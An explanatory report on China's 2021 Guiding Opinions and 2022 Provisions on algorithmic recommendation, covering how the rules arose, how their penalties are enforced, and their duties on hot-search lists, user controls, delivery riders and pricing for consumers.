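# China's 2021 Guiding Opinions on Algorithm Governance and 2022 Algorithm Recommendation Provisions

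## Where the rules came from and how the two documents work

Two documents set out how the Chinese state governs the algorithms behind news feeds, search results, online shops and delivery apps. The Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms, dated 17 September 2021, set goals for government offices for the following three years. The Provisions on the Management of Algorithmic Recommendation in Internet Information Services, in force since 1 March 2022, bind companies and carry penalties. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the work on both.

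Although the Provisions do not contain the phrase "artificial intelligence," the officials who later wrote China's rules on deepfakes and generative AI reused tools from them, above all a state registry of algorithms. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan (2024) counts the Provisions and a 2022 rule on synthetic media as the first detailed, binding regulations that any country put into effect on some of the most common uses of AI. *A Panoramic Analysis of China's AI Regulations* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026), a survey for the law firm Han Kun, still begins with the Provisions.

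A recommendation algorithm is a program that picks a few items from a large collection to show a particular user and decides their order. It usually predicts from past behaviour what the user will click on or watch. According to the CAC's August 2022 list of registered algorithms, NetEase News uses a person's earlier clicks and user tags (labels the platform attaches to a person, such as an interest) to choose the stories in its phone notifications, while the news app Yidian Zixun relies on data such as clicks and viewing time.

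### Toutiao and the missing editor

The Communist Party's history of managing the press helps explain why China started regulating AI with news feeds. Sheehan writes that since 1949 the party had largely decided which stories the media showed readers. Non-state newspapers and websites made that harder, but there was always a person to hold responsible for featuring a story. In 2012 ByteDance, which later made TikTok, launched Toutiao ("Headlines"), a news app that used an algorithm to fill each reader's feed according to their interests. By 2016 it was the most popular news app in China.

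In December 2016 ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told the business magazine *Caijing* that Toutiao was a neutral platform that matched people with what they wanted to read, vulgar or not. He said it was not his company's job to instil values and that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief. These comments were politically risky because Xi Jinping had demanded earlier that year that official media serve the party. On 23 December the party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, responded with an editorial that did not name Toutiao but argued that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

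The paper's website returned to the subject with an article a day from 18 to 20 September 2017. It blamed the spread of vulgar content on algorithms replacing editors, warned of an "information cocoon" in which readers never see other views, and accused Toutiao of harming creators by infringing copyright. The series ended by calling for better regulation.

Officials could also act against companies more directly. In December 2017 the CAC's Beijing branch summoned Toutiao's managers over vulgar content and over running a news platform without a permit. Two days later Toutiao shut its "Society" channel and replaced its default feed with a "New Era" channel, named after one of Xi's political slogans. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and the broadcasting regulator permanently closed another ByteDance app, which was used for sharing jokes.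 Zhang apologised publicly and promised to bring his algorithms into line with national values.

Sheehan thinks the core motive for the later rules was control over what gets pushed to readers. The sequence of events supports him, since the complaint about the missing editor came early and recurred. The other complaints also had some basis. State television had exposed dubious medical advertisements on Toutiao, and an employee of another algorithm-driven app told Sheehan that the team added sexual content to people's feeds whenever monthly user numbers fell.

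In 2019 the CAC began to build a policy that went beyond punishing companies one at a time. It got an industry alliance to set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which included companies, universities and think tanks. The committee wrote a voluntary pledge and technical requirements for news recommendation, and by 2020 the alliance was offering a certificate based on those requirements. The CAC also issued two rules. The November 2019 rule on online audio and video dealt with deepfakes. The December 2019 rule on the "online information content ecosystem" sorted content into what the state encourages, discourages and bans. It required platforms to use personalisation to promote the encouraged kind, and to have staff intervene manually in lists of hot topics and top searches. It also required platforms to respect users' right to make choices, but did not define what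 that meant in practice.

In December 2020 the party's Central Committee included recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in a long list of matters that needed legislation, in an outline for building a "rule of law-based society" by 2025. Sheehan reads this more as a success for the CAC than as an order from the top, since the CAC had spent three years making itself the obvious regulator for both topics and had now got them onto the leadership's list. By then other people were also raising concerns, most visibly after a September 2020 magazine exposé about the delivery times that algorithms set for food couriers.

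### The Guiding Opinions: goals without penalties

The draft of the detailed Provisions came out before the more general Guiding Opinions. The CAC published the draft on 27 August 2021 (DigiChina, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)*, 2021) and took comments until 26 September. The agencies signed the Guiding Opinions in the middle of the comment period and published them on 29 September, three days after it ended. So the CAC was already writing rules on algorithms when the agencies urged regulators, in the Guiding Opinions, to speed up that work.

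Nine bodies issued the Guiding Opinions: the CAC; the party's Central Propaganda Department; the ministries of education, science and technology, industry and information technology, public security, and culture and tourism; the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which handles competition and consumer protection; and the broadcasting regulator. They addressed the document to their provincial offices, not to companies. DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening Overall Governance of Internet Information Service Algorithms* (2021) has the full text in Chinese and English.

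The stated aim is to build, in about three years, a complete system for governing the security of algorithms. It has three targets:

- **A governance mechanism**, meaning laws and policies that make clear what government, companies, industry bodies and internet users each have to do.
- **A supervision system** that joins risk monitoring, security assessment, ethics review, the filing of algorithms with the state and the punishment of violations.
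- **An algorithm ecosystem** in which algorithms are fair, transparent, secure and home-grown, and full of "positive energy", the party's term for uplifting content in line with its values.

The most important sentence for companies makes them primarily responsible for the outcomes of the algorithms they use. This rules out the position Zhang took in 2016, when he presented the feed as a neutral match between readers and stories. The Chinese text also includes a duty for companies to set up an ethics review system. DigiChina's English version omits this duty, but Xinhua's *China to tighten regulation of algorithms related to internet information services* (2021) mentions it.

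Regulators are to monitor algorithms day to day: what data they use, where companies apply them, and how they affect the spread of information, markets and user behaviour. Specialist teams are to analyse how the algorithms work, look for flaws in design and deployment, and assess the risks, with ideological risk listed before social fairness and ethics. A filing system is to help the state identify which algorithms exist and sort them into grades. Officials should also press companies to disclose their algorithms' basic principles, decision standards and optimisation objectives. An optimisation objective is the quantity an algorithm is designed to maximise, such as the minutes a person spends watching. Regulators who know the objective know what a feed is for, which they could not learn from a list of its input data.

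The Guiding Opinions are guidance, so they cannot create penalties. Xinhua reported that violations would be severely punished, but an official who wants to fine a platform needs legal authority from another source. In a notice dated 15 November 2021, the State Council (2021), China's cabinet, reminded officials that administrative documents below the rank of a formal rule may not create penalties, and that any they do create are void.

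The Provisions are a departmental rule, according to the legal database China Justice Observer (2022). One or more ministries issue such a rule, which applies nationwide and may impose modest penalties. Under the State Council's rules on rule-making, as amended in 2017, ministries may not add to the duties of citizens or companies without a basis in a law or a State Council regulation, decision or order. This is presumably why the first article of the Provisions names the statutes they are based on, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law.

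### What the Provisions cover and who enforces them

The CAC approved the final text on 16 November 2021. The heads of four agencies signed it on 31 December and published it on 4 January 2022. The next day, the *Qilu Evening News* (2022), a provincial paper, reported the official reasons for the rules: algorithmic discrimination, higher prices for loyal customers, addictive designs, and threats to "ideological security". Its headline was about the ban on using algorithms to influence public opinion online.

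In ordinary speech a search engine does not "recommend" anything, and neither does a system that sends a courier to a restaurant. Both fall under the Provisions. Article 2, in the translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), defines algorithmic recommendation as the use of any of five kinds of algorithm to provide information to users:

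| Kind of algorithm | Example |
|---|---|
| Generation or synthesis | software that produces text, images or voices |
| Personalised recommendation | a news or video feed |
| Ranking and selection | a list of trending topics |
| Search and filtering | a search engine |
| Dispatching and decision-making | a system that assigns orders to couriers |

The definition adds "and other such" after the five types, so it can cover others. It doesn't require machine learning, so a simple ranking formula is covered as well as a neural network. The rules apply only when a company uses the algorithm to give users information and offers the service in mainland China. Such a company is a provider.

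The CAC issued the draft alone and reserved supervision and enforcement for itself and its local offices. Three more agencies signed the final version: the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees telecoms; the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police; and SAMR. Chinese technology rules often develop this way. According to Sheehan, a bureau inside the CAC writes a text with the help of outside experts, sometimes more than a hundred, and circulates it first to the other bureaus and then to the ministries. After the public has commented, the ministries review it again, and those with a stake may sign. A ministry can ask for changes in return for its signature. The final Provisions contain a new article against monopolistic conduct, and Sheehan and DigiChina both think SAMR was probably behind it.

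Under Article 3, the CAC now coordinates, while the telecoms, police and market authorities and "other relevant departments" each supervise within their own duties. The same split applies in the provinces. The Provisions do not assign specific articles to specific agencies. The responsible agency is fairly obvious in some cases, such as unfair pricing, which is SAMR's usual business. It is less obvious in others, such as the article that protects workers, since the labour ministry is not among the four signatories.

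### How the penalties work

The Provisions set out two routes to a penalty, depending on which article a provider has breached. The article numbers below follow the official Chinese text (2021) because the DigiChina translation prints one number twice in Article 31.

| | Articles breached | What they deal with |
|---|---|---|
| **Article 31**: the Provisions set a penalty of their own | 7, 8, 9 (first paragraph), 10, 14, 16, 17, 22, 24, 26 | internal safeguards, addictive design, labels on synthetic content, user tags, fake accounts and rigged rankings, disclosure, the off switch, complaints, filing |
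| **Article 32**: only other laws and rules apply | 6, 9 (second paragraph), 11, 13, 15, 18, 19, 20, 21, 27, 28 (second paragraph) | positive energy, unlawful content, prominent positions, news, competition, minors, the elderly, workers, consumers, security assessment, cooperation with inspectors |

A provider that offers no way to switch off personalised recommendations breaches Article 17 of the Provisions. If a law or State Council regulation already sets a penalty for this, the agency in charge applies it. Otherwise, the agency issues a warning or public criticism and orders the provider to fix the problem by a deadline. The agency orders the provider to temporarily stop updating its information and fines it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly 1,600 to 16,000 US dollars at the time) only if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Conduct that also breaks public-order or criminal law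 is punished under those laws.

The draft set the fine at 5,000 to 30,000 yuan. The new maximum matches the ceiling in a State Council notice of 15 November 2021, which limits the fines a departmental rule can set in ordinary cases where no law yet provides for one. The notice overrides earlier State Council documents that differ from it. The CAC approved the Provisions the next day, and the drafters seem to have set the fine as high as they could. It is still a trivial sum for a company of ByteDance's size. A halt to updates is more serious, because a news feed with nothing new soon loses its readers.

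A breach of an Article 32 duty does not trigger any of these steps. The agencies must apply whatever other laws, regulations and departmental rules say about the conduct, and if those contain no penalty, the Provisions do not supply one. An amended Cybersecurity Law with heavier penalties took effect on 1 January 2026, as *Huanqiu* reported in *The Newly Revised Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect Today* (2026). Where that law covers a breach, companies now face those heavier penalties even though the Provisions have not changed.

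The penalties for some duties changed between the draft and the final text. In the DigiChina translation of the draft, a direct fine backed the duty to fill front pages and trending lists with content that reflects the "mainstream value orientation", meaning officially approved values, while enforcement of the duty to let users turn off recommendations depended on other laws. In the final version, the duty to let users turn off recommendations carries the direct fine, and the content duty depends on other laws. The article closest to the original dispute with Toutiao therefore has no fine of its own. The party still has other ways to act against platforms, since the CAC pulled Toutiao from the app stores in 2018, years before the Provisions existed.

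Article 12, on varying what users see and making rankings easier to understand, is on neither list because the final text only encourages providers to follow it. Under Article 33, providers that register an algorithm by deceit lose the registration and receive a warning or public criticism. In serious cases, they face the same suspension and fine as under Article 31.

Under the State Council's notice, fines in a departmental rule are a stopgap. If they need to last, the ministry should ask for them to be put in a law or a State Council regulation. A step of this kind is under way for the whole field. On 3 July 2026 the CAC (2026) opened a second round of comment, running until 2 August, on a revised draft of the Internet Information Service Measures, the regulation on which the Provisions partly rest. The draft would expand that regulation from 27 articles to 94, according to MLex's *China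 proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services* (2026). *Yicai* (2026) reports that a new section on "intelligent information services" regulates recommendation algorithms, forbids providers to force such services on users and protects people who work through platforms. If the State Council adopts the draft, these duties will rest on a higher-ranking text that is not subject to the 100,000 yuan limit.

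## What platforms must show and what users can control

The Provisions let platforms keep using algorithms to choose what people see, but impose duties on them at each stage, from when someone uploads a video to when it appears on another person's screen. They also give users some control over their feeds, though less than the draft offered.

### From upload to front page

A provider first screens a new video using a "feature database", which Article 9 requires it to keep. The database contains words, images or other patterns that software uses to recognise unlawful and harmful material. If the video is unlawful, the provider must stop it spreading at once, delete it, keep a record and report it to the CAC and other authorities. If the video is "harmful", which means discouraged but not banned, the provider handles it under the CAC's December 2019 content rule. If the video is computer-generated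 and has no label, the provider must add one before letting it spread further.

The rules for news are stricter. Article 13, which was not in the draft, requires providers that carry news to have a state permit. It bars them from using software to fabricate news and from spreading reports, even true ones, from outlets the state has not approved.

The platform then works out who might want to see the video, usually with the help of user tags. Article 10 forbids providers from recording unlawful or harmful keywords as a person's interests and recommending content on that basis. If someone keeps watching clips about gambling, which is illegal in mainland China, the platform may not list gambling among their interests and send them more.

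The draft of Article 10 also banned "discriminatory or biased user tags", but the final text does not, as DigiChina pointed out when it compared the two versions. The article therefore doesn't stop a platform from tagging someone as poor, for example, although other articles, such as the one on unfair pricing, limit what the platform can do with the tag.

Article 11 covers the parts of an app that most people see whatever their interests: the front page and first screen, hot-search terms, selected topics, ranking lists and pop-up windows. Providers must actively fill these with information that reflects the mainstream value orientation, and they must have a way for staff to intervene manually. Article 6 requires the whole service to spread positive energy. Its final version also requires providers to take measures against harmful information, whereas the draft only forbade them to spread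 illegal information.

### Which interventions are allowed

Article 14 seems to forbid what Article 11 requires. It bans fraud, such as fake accounts and fake likes, and bars providers from using algorithms to block information, recommend things excessively, manipulate rankings or control hot searches. It also mentions influencing online public opinion. A platform that puts approved values at the top of its hot-search list is controlling hot searches, presumably to influence opinion.

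The wording allows two ways to reconcile Articles 11 and 14, but neither works very well. DigiChina's English translation of Article 14 lists influencing public opinion as a separate banned act, while the Chinese reads more naturally as banning interference with rankings only when it influences opinion or evades supervision. That narrower ban still covers promoting official values. Alternatively, Article 14 could apply to algorithms and Article 11 to intervention by hand. But Article 6 calls for the recommendation service itself to spread "positive energy", which on a large platform means changing the algorithm.

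More plausibly, the two articles differ over whose purposes an intervention serves. Platforms may not rig rankings for money, for their own protection or to evade the regulator, but they must adjust them in favour of official values. The CAC's treatment of Weibo, a microblogging site, fits this reading. In June 2020 the regulator suspended Weibo's hot-search list for a week because the company had interfered with online communication. Since 2021 Weibo has kept a slot above the list's first position, often for "positive" content. *Competition for popularity and interventions on a Chinese microblogging site* (Cui and Kertész, 2022) reports both facts.

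The Provisions do not spell out this distinction, so a company that wants to know whether it may move a scandal down the list has to find out how the regulator views it. The draft named one purely commercial abuse, self-preferencing, where a platform ranks its own products above others'. The final Article 14 omits it, and the new article on competition does not use the term either.

### How much official content the rankings carry

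Researchers had found signs of intervention in Chinese rankings before the Provisions existed. Weibo says that it ranks topics by a "hotness" score, and in August 2021 it published the formula:

H = (S + D + R) × I

Here S is the volume of searches for a topic, D the amount of discussion, R the number of times people read posts about it, and I the rate at which they interact with the search results page. To test whether the list behaved as if a formula alone produced it, Cui and Kertész recorded it every five minutes from 22 May to 29 September 2020 and counted how many different hashtags passed through each position. This number should change smoothly from one position to the next on an undisturbed list, but it dropped sharply at positions 8, 16, 28 and 33. When they simulated a list with a barrier at one position that made it hard for topics to move past in either direction, they got the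 same kind of dip.

International topics, mostly political ones, made up a much larger share of the long-staying hashtags at three of the four positions than elsewhere. Almost no new topics joined the list between midnight and 7 a.m., a sharper drop than users' activity would explain. The method cannot identify who intervened or why. Cui and Kertész suspect the platform, because outsiders would find it hard to target such exact positions.

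Official accounts already had a large presence on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, in 2020. Lu and Pan (2022), in *The Pervasive Presence of Chinese Government Content on Douyin Trending Videos*, recorded the app's trending topics every hour from 18 March to 17 June 2020 and gathered 50,813 videos linked to them. Of the videos that were not about Covid-19, accounts belonging to the party, the government or official media made 42.5%, ordinary users 30.8%, celebrities 14.7% and non-official media 12.0%.

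Only about a third of the official videos were propaganda, even under Lu and Pan's broad definition, which included attacks on foreign countries and other outgroups and anything about the Chinese state, even road-closure notices. Another 30% were human-interest stories, and 8.1% were positive-energy stories with no link to the government, such as one about a courier who saved six people.

A large share of the trending page doesn't prove that Douyin favoured these accounts, because some of their videos may simply have been popular. Lu and Pan note that Douyin has promoted certain topics together with government departments. But officials also seem to have learned to make videos people want to watch. A later study of state-made Douyin videos, summarised in SCCEI's *Propaganda from the Bottom Up*, found that local governments' videos drew more likes, shares and comments than central ones and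 dealt more with everyday virtue than with ideology.

In March 2025 Weibo's chief executive, Wang Gaofei, told a forum in Nanning that media organisations were the source of 96% of the social and current-affairs topics on the platform's hot-search list in 2024. *What Kind of Internet Algorithms Do We Need Today?* (Li, Lei and Zhou, 2025) explains that media accounts can attach labels such as "refuting rumours", "official response" or "themed publicity" to their posts, and that Weibo gives extra weight to original posts based on those labels. This is the kind of promotion Articles 6 and 11 call for. Wang gave no matching figure for the years before 2022, so the 96% figure can't show how much the Provisions changed.

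Yingdan Lu's team has since studied the video site Bilibili, according to Bruns's (2026) conference notes, *Impacts of Social Media Algorithms on The Amplification of Chinese State Propaganda*. The team collected the site's 100 trending videos every hour for 91 days, along with the top ten recommendations for each. When a state account made the trending video, state accounts also made over 80% of the recommended videos. That share was lower for entertainment videos than for political ones.

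Lu concludes that the algorithm systematically reinforces state content while leaving room for the company's commercial interests. Part of the effect could simply come from recommending similar videos, since any system that does so tends to follow one official news clip with another. The weaker result for entertainment is compatible with both explanations. None of these studies compares the same ranking before and after March 2022, and without that comparison nobody can tell how much of the official content is due to Article 11.

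### Repetition, addiction and overspending

Article 8 requires providers to check their algorithms, data and results regularly, and forbids models that break the law or ethical norms, for example by leading users into addiction or excessive spending. The draft referred to "high-value" spending, so the final wording can also cover many small purchases. Neither version defines addiction or sets a threshold for it.

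That makes the ban hard to enforce, as Xiong Jie, an IT professional, explained in March 2022 in *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off*, which the think tank CSIS translated. An inspector who finds an illegal post knows at once that screening has failed, but the harm from a recommendation algorithm shows up only in statistics, across many users and a long period. It is therefore difficult even to confirm that a company has carried out a proper check.

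Li Liang, a vice-president of Douyin, said in January 2025 that the company's main measure of success was long-term user retention. In *Huanqiu*'s report of the interview, he argued that this made the algorithm account for people's lasting interests, and that Douyin had no commercial reason to trap them in an information cocoon. He may be right that Douyin has a reason to offer variety, since bored users leave. But retention figures count people who can't stop watching along with those who are satisfied, and don't distinguish between them.

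Article 12 encourages providers to remove duplicates and to "scatter" similar items so that they don't appear in a row. (DigiChina translates 去重 as "de-weighting", but the term means de-duplication; 重 can mean either "weight" or "repeat".) The draft would have required these techniques, along with clearer rules for ranking and search.

### What users can see and change

Article 16 requires providers to tell users clearly that they use recommendation algorithms and to publish the algorithms' basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms. For example, the notice for Diantao, a livestream shopping app from Alibaba, says that the app uses browsing and search records and device information to predict what groups of people like, ranks livestreams and videos accordingly, and spaces out similar items. It also tells users how to hide a streamer and where to find the personalisation setting. It gives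 the algorithm's purpose as showing users livestreams or videos, but does not say what the algorithm is designed to maximise.

Some companies have gone further. Douyin opened a website about its algorithms in March 2025, which had more than two million visits in under a year, according to *Huanqiu*'s *Douyin Launches "Algorithm Experience"*. The site later added an animation that lets visitors watch the system score how well a video suits an imaginary user, then add randomness and see the recommendations become more varied. But in August 2025 the internet regulator in Beijing still had to order major platforms to publish the rationale, aims and mechanisms of their algorithms, as MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator in Beijing tells platforms to disclose algorithm rules* (2025) reports. Article 16 had required much the same for over three years, so compliance until then was probably patchy.

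Article 17 contains the main user controls. A provider must offer either an option that does not rely on the user's personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn algorithmic recommendations off. The provider chooses which to offer. If a user turns recommendations off, the provider must stop them immediately. Users must also be able to choose or delete the tags that describe them.

The draft would also have let users revise their tags. A commentary the CAC published in March 2022, *Standardized Algorithm Recommendations* in CSIS's translation, says the words "select or delete" reflect the interests of several parties. It does not name the parties, but they presumably include platforms, since users who can rewrite their tags can also feed the system false information.

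The drafters made a bigger change to the rule on decisions that seriously affect a user's rights and interests. In DigiChina's translation of the draft, users who believed an algorithm had affected them in this way could demand that the company explain the decision and improve or remedy the situation. The final version instead requires the company to explain and bear responsibility "according to the law". Users can no longer start the process under this rule, and what the company owes them depends on other statutes. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law fills part of the gap by letting people demand an explanation of automated decisions that have a major effect on them, and refuse decisions that software alone has made. It does not replace the draft's general right to a remedy.

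The Provisions have separate articles for minors and the elderly. Article 18 requires providers to develop versions of their services for minors. Providers may not recommend content to minors that could lead them to copy dangerous behaviour or pick up bad habits, and may not use algorithms to get them addicted to the internet. Article 19, which was not in the draft, requires providers to consider what elderly users need when they travel, see a doctor, shop or run errands, and to watch for online fraud.

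Article 22 requires providers to set up a convenient channel for users' appeals and the public's reports, and to state how they handle cases and how long they take to reply. It sets no maximum reply time, so a company can choose a long one.

### What the off switch leaves in place

When a user turns off personalisation, the platform stops using their tags and history to choose items for them, but it still screens content and decides what everyone sees on the front page and the hot-search list. Article 11 applies to those pages regardless of a user's settings, so users have no right to a feed free of "positive energy" content. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026), a legal paper, similarly argues that users who opt out still get a general recommendation algorithm that holds back copyright-infringing material.

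The Provisions also don't say what should replace the personalised feed. A platform could show posts in chronological order, the most popular items or a selection by editors. Companies earn more when people keep scrolling, so they have a reason to make the alternative dull.

When the Provisions took effect, Xiong looked for the switch to turn off personalisation in several large apps and tried it on the question-and-answer site Zhihu and the shopping site Taobao. Finding it took some effort, even though he knew what he was looking for. After he turned off personalisation on Zhihu, its "Select" page showed him no more than three new items a day. Old answers kept coming back, sometimes twice on the same page, and nothing from the site's own list of hot topics appeared there. He suspected that Zhihu was trying to wear users down until they turned personalisation on again. He suggested that regulators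 require platforms to get express permission before personalising, as European law does for cookies.

His test was a rough count by one person in the first days of the new rules, and Zhihu may have changed its feed since. No public study appears to have measured how long ordinary users take to find the switch, what share of them use it, or how their feeds change afterwards. The platforms must have figures for the share who use it.

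### The 2024–25 campaign and the industry standard

In November 2024 the CAC and the other three agencies behind the Provisions launched a campaign against "typical problems" with platform algorithms, including information cocoons and rigged rankings. The Standard's *China launches campaign to enhance governance over algorithm issues* (2024) describes three stages. Companies inspected themselves until 31 December, officials checked the results in January, and an in-depth assessment was due by 14 February 2025.

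The agencies also issued a checklist, which Cai Ming of the law firm Guantao has set out for companies. Several items seem to address Xiong's complaints. For instance, turning off recommendations must not impair normal use of the app, and the app may not keep asking people to turn them back on. Platforms should also have measures against repetitive content, including de-duplication and scattering, so the campaign revived a demand that the agencies had softened after the draft.

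The CAC reported on progress on 22 May 2025. Douyin had added a tool that let people review what they had recently watched and adjust their preferences, and the lifestyle app Xiaohongshu had added an "Explore More" button. Weibo, WeChat, Kuaishou and Bilibili had also made changes. But a CAC official conceded that some features were ineffective and that the quality of recommended content was still low, according to *Douyin, Xiaohongshu, Other Platforms Tweak Algorithms* (Dou, 2025). The regulator promised regular inspections. Dou's report gives no figures on whether people used the new features or whether their feeds became more varied.

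Later that year, some of these expectations went into an industry standard, the Internet Society of China's *Management Specification for Recommendation Algorithms of Internet Platform Enterprises* (T/ISC 0091-2025), which took effect on 24 December. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, proposed the standard and wrote it with Kuaishou, Alibaba, the travel company Tongcheng and the firms behind Meituan and Didi. The standard is voluntary, so ignoring it does not in itself break the law.

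| | Provisions (2022) | Campaign checklist (2024) | T/ISC 0091-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Off switch** | an option without personal characteristics, or a convenient off switch | no loss of normal use, no frequent pop-ups asking users to switch back | a convenient off switch for personalised recommendation |
| **Tags** | users can choose or delete them | users can skip choosing them, and can view and manage those in use | users can choose them and mark items "not interested"; a control for the strength of each content type is recommended |
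| **Repetition** | de-duplication and scattering encouraged | measures against it expected | no highly uniform content that induces addiction; scattering recommended |
| **Hot lists** | no manipulation, but active display of approved values | published ranking rules with examples, logs, checks for fake accounts | objective and fair order, with staff review |

The standard repeats the tension between Articles 11 and 14. It directs platforms to keep hot lists objective and fair, but also to filter out unlawful content and anything unsuitable for wide publicity under policy documents, and to recommend "high-quality, compliant" content more strongly.

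The standard suggests judging how well a recommendation algorithm works by the range of content it covers, how closely its choices match users' interests, and how satisfied users are. It also recommends surveys on unfair treatment and intrusive notifications. It does not recommend that companies count how many people turn personalisation off.

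## Duties toward workers and consumers

Articles 20 and 21 of the Provisions protect people who can lose money because of an algorithm. Article 20 covers couriers and drivers who get their work through an app, and Article 21 covers shoppers who pay the price an app shows them. Article 15 protects rival companies. None of the three articles sets its own fine, so any penalty has to come from other laws or rules.

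### How an app manages a rider

When someone orders dinner, the delivery platform's algorithms choose a rider, set the delivery time, plan the route and calculate the rider's pay. The choice of rider can depend on past work. Zhou Yunchuan, a rider in Chongqing who delivers over 2,000 orders a month, told *Workers' Daily* (2026) that harder-working riders get priority and better orders. Many therefore start early and work longer hours to keep that priority.

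For years, delivery platforms could cut riders' pay for late deliveries, even when the riders had not caused the delay. An app might allow 35 minutes for an order: 12 for cooking, 18 for the ride and 5 to reach the customer's door. If the kitchen takes 20 minutes and a queue for the lift adds 4, a rider who travels at exactly the expected speed arrives 12 minutes late. The rider can make up that time only on the road. A commentary in *National Business Daily* (2026) points out that platforms could measure delays from traffic, kitchens and locked gates, yet riders paid for them.

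### From a magazine exposé to Article 20

In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* ("People") published "Delivery Workers, Trapped in the System", which described how tight deadlines and low pay pushed food delivery riders to run red lights and ride against traffic, sometimes fatally. According to Sheehan, the article drew on years of surveys by Chinese labour sociologists. About 6 million people delivered food in China at the time, and two platforms, Meituan and Ele.me, had 98% of the market.

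The article caused a public outcry. Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time, but many commentators said this just moved the burden onto customers. In July 2021, seven agencies led by SAMR and the CAC issued guidance on food delivery workers, telling platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest algorithm" when setting workloads and delivery times. If past trips on a route took between 24 and 40 minutes, a strict standard would be close to 24 minutes and a moderate one near the middle of the range.

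The CAC published its draft of the Provisions a month later. Advisers on the drafting told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article and the reaction to it had prompted the rules on workers. The draft already had an article on workers (Article 17 in DigiChina's translation), although Sheehan lists Article 20 among the additions to the final text. Article 17 required platforms to "establish and perfect" their algorithms for orders, pay, working time and rewards, and to protect workers' rights in general terms. The final version specifically names the rights to pay and to rest and holidays. The Chinese text also lists penalties next to rewards, but the translation omits them.

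Article 20 sets no minimum wage, limit on hours or method for calculating delivery times. It doesn't restrict fines or require platforms to consult riders. It protects only workers' "lawful" rights, and because many riders had no proper employment contract, it was unclear how much of the labour law on rest and holidays applied to them.

Companies did respond. An engineering manager at one of the delivery platforms told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. In its public entry in the algorithm registry, Meituan says that its system generates four estimates of the delivery time and uses the longest. The entry doesn't explain how generous those estimates are. If they were 31, 34, 36 and 39 minutes, the rider would get 39, four minutes more than the average. If Meituan then shortened each estimate by six minutes, the rider would get 33, and the entry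 would still be accurate.

The authorities were much less willing to let riders press their own demands. Strikes had become more frequent before the exposé, and police often detained the leaders. In January 2021 an Ele.me driver set himself on fire over unpaid wages, and shortly afterwards the authorities arrested a prominent labour organiser. Sheehan considers it standard for the state to arrest people who organise without permission while making policy to deal with the cause of the anger. Riders therefore depended on officials and companies to turn Article 20 into actual pay and rest.

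### One hotel room, two prices

Article 21 prohibits companies from using algorithms to set unreasonably different prices or other terms for consumers based on their preferences, trading habits or similar characteristics. The rule addresses a practice that Chinese consumers call "big data kill-the-familiar". *Regulators clamp down on platform misdeeds* (Cheng, 2026) describes it as charging frequent or repeat customers more than new ones.

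A travel app probably breaches Article 21 if it charges one customer more than another for the same hotel room because of their booking habits. For example, it might show 560 yuan to a customer who has booked through the app thirty times and rarely compares prices, but 500 yuan to one who often leaves without booking, even though both look up the room at the same moment, for the same night and with the same cancellation terms.

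The app might instead list the room at 560 yuan for everyone but give new customers a 60-yuan coupon. A regular customer would still pay more because of her trading history, though many people would consider a welcome offer fair. The Provisions, like the draft, don't define "unreasonable" or list any exceptions, so it is unclear whether such a coupon is allowed, how large it may be and how long it may last. A customer who sees a higher price also can't easily tell whether it comes from her profile or from a coupon she didn't get.

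Officials had other laws to use. In November 2021 Shanghai's market regulator (2021) issued trial guidelines on marketing algorithms that cited six statutes, including the consumer protection, pricing and e-commerce laws. SAMR and the CAC (2025) set a clearer national rule in their measures on online trading platforms, signed in December 2025 and in force since 1 February 2026. Article 31 bars a platform from using its rules to charge different prices for the same product on equal terms without consumers' knowledge. It would prohibit a hidden surcharge for regular customers but probably allow an openly advertised coupon.

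The measures also set a penalty by referring to Article 56 of the consumer protection law, which allows fines of up to ten times the unlawful gains, or up to 500,000 yuan if there were none. They define a platform "rule" as a service agreement or trading rule that the platform drafts in advance for users in general. A model that calculates a new price for each visitor does not clearly fit this definition, but regulators will probably read it broadly, since this kind of pricing is one of the practices the measures target.

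Article 15 of the Provisions forbids companies from using algorithms to unreasonably restrict or disrupt other internet services, or to engage in monopolistic or unfair competition. The draft had mentioned unfair competition only in its article on fake accounts and rigged rankings. The 2026 measures are more specific about merchants, forbidding a platform from forcing them to sell only on that platform or to sell below cost.

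### The negative list

In January 2026 the CAC issued a trial negative list of algorithm practices that food delivery, ride-hailing, freight, shopping, travel and ticketing platforms must end. MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026) reports that the CAC called in 19 platforms in early February to press them on the list. By 8 May, 14 platforms had made 63 changes and 139 commitments, according to TechNode's *China orders major tech platforms to tighten algorithm rules* (2026). *Workers' Daily* reports that the companies had another 125 items to carry out by set deadlines.

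The examples in the table come from *Workers' Daily* and, for consumer prices, from Xinhua's *China pledges to step up algorithm governance on lifestyle service platforms* (2026). Taobao Flash Sale is the new name of Ele.me.

| | What the platforms reported or promised |
|---|---|
| **Orders** | Didi and T3, two ride-hailing companies, make distance the main factor; food delivery riders can adjust how many orders they carry at once, up to a cap |
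| **Delivery times** | customers see a time window; Meituan will explore adding at least 15 minutes in some cases |
| **Lateness** | Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale have dropped fines; JD is reducing them |
| **Commission** | Didi lowered its maximum from 29% to 27% of a fare and refunds whatever exceeds a monthly average of 25% |
| **Consumer prices** | no differences, on identical terms, based on browsing history, spending records or willingness to pay |

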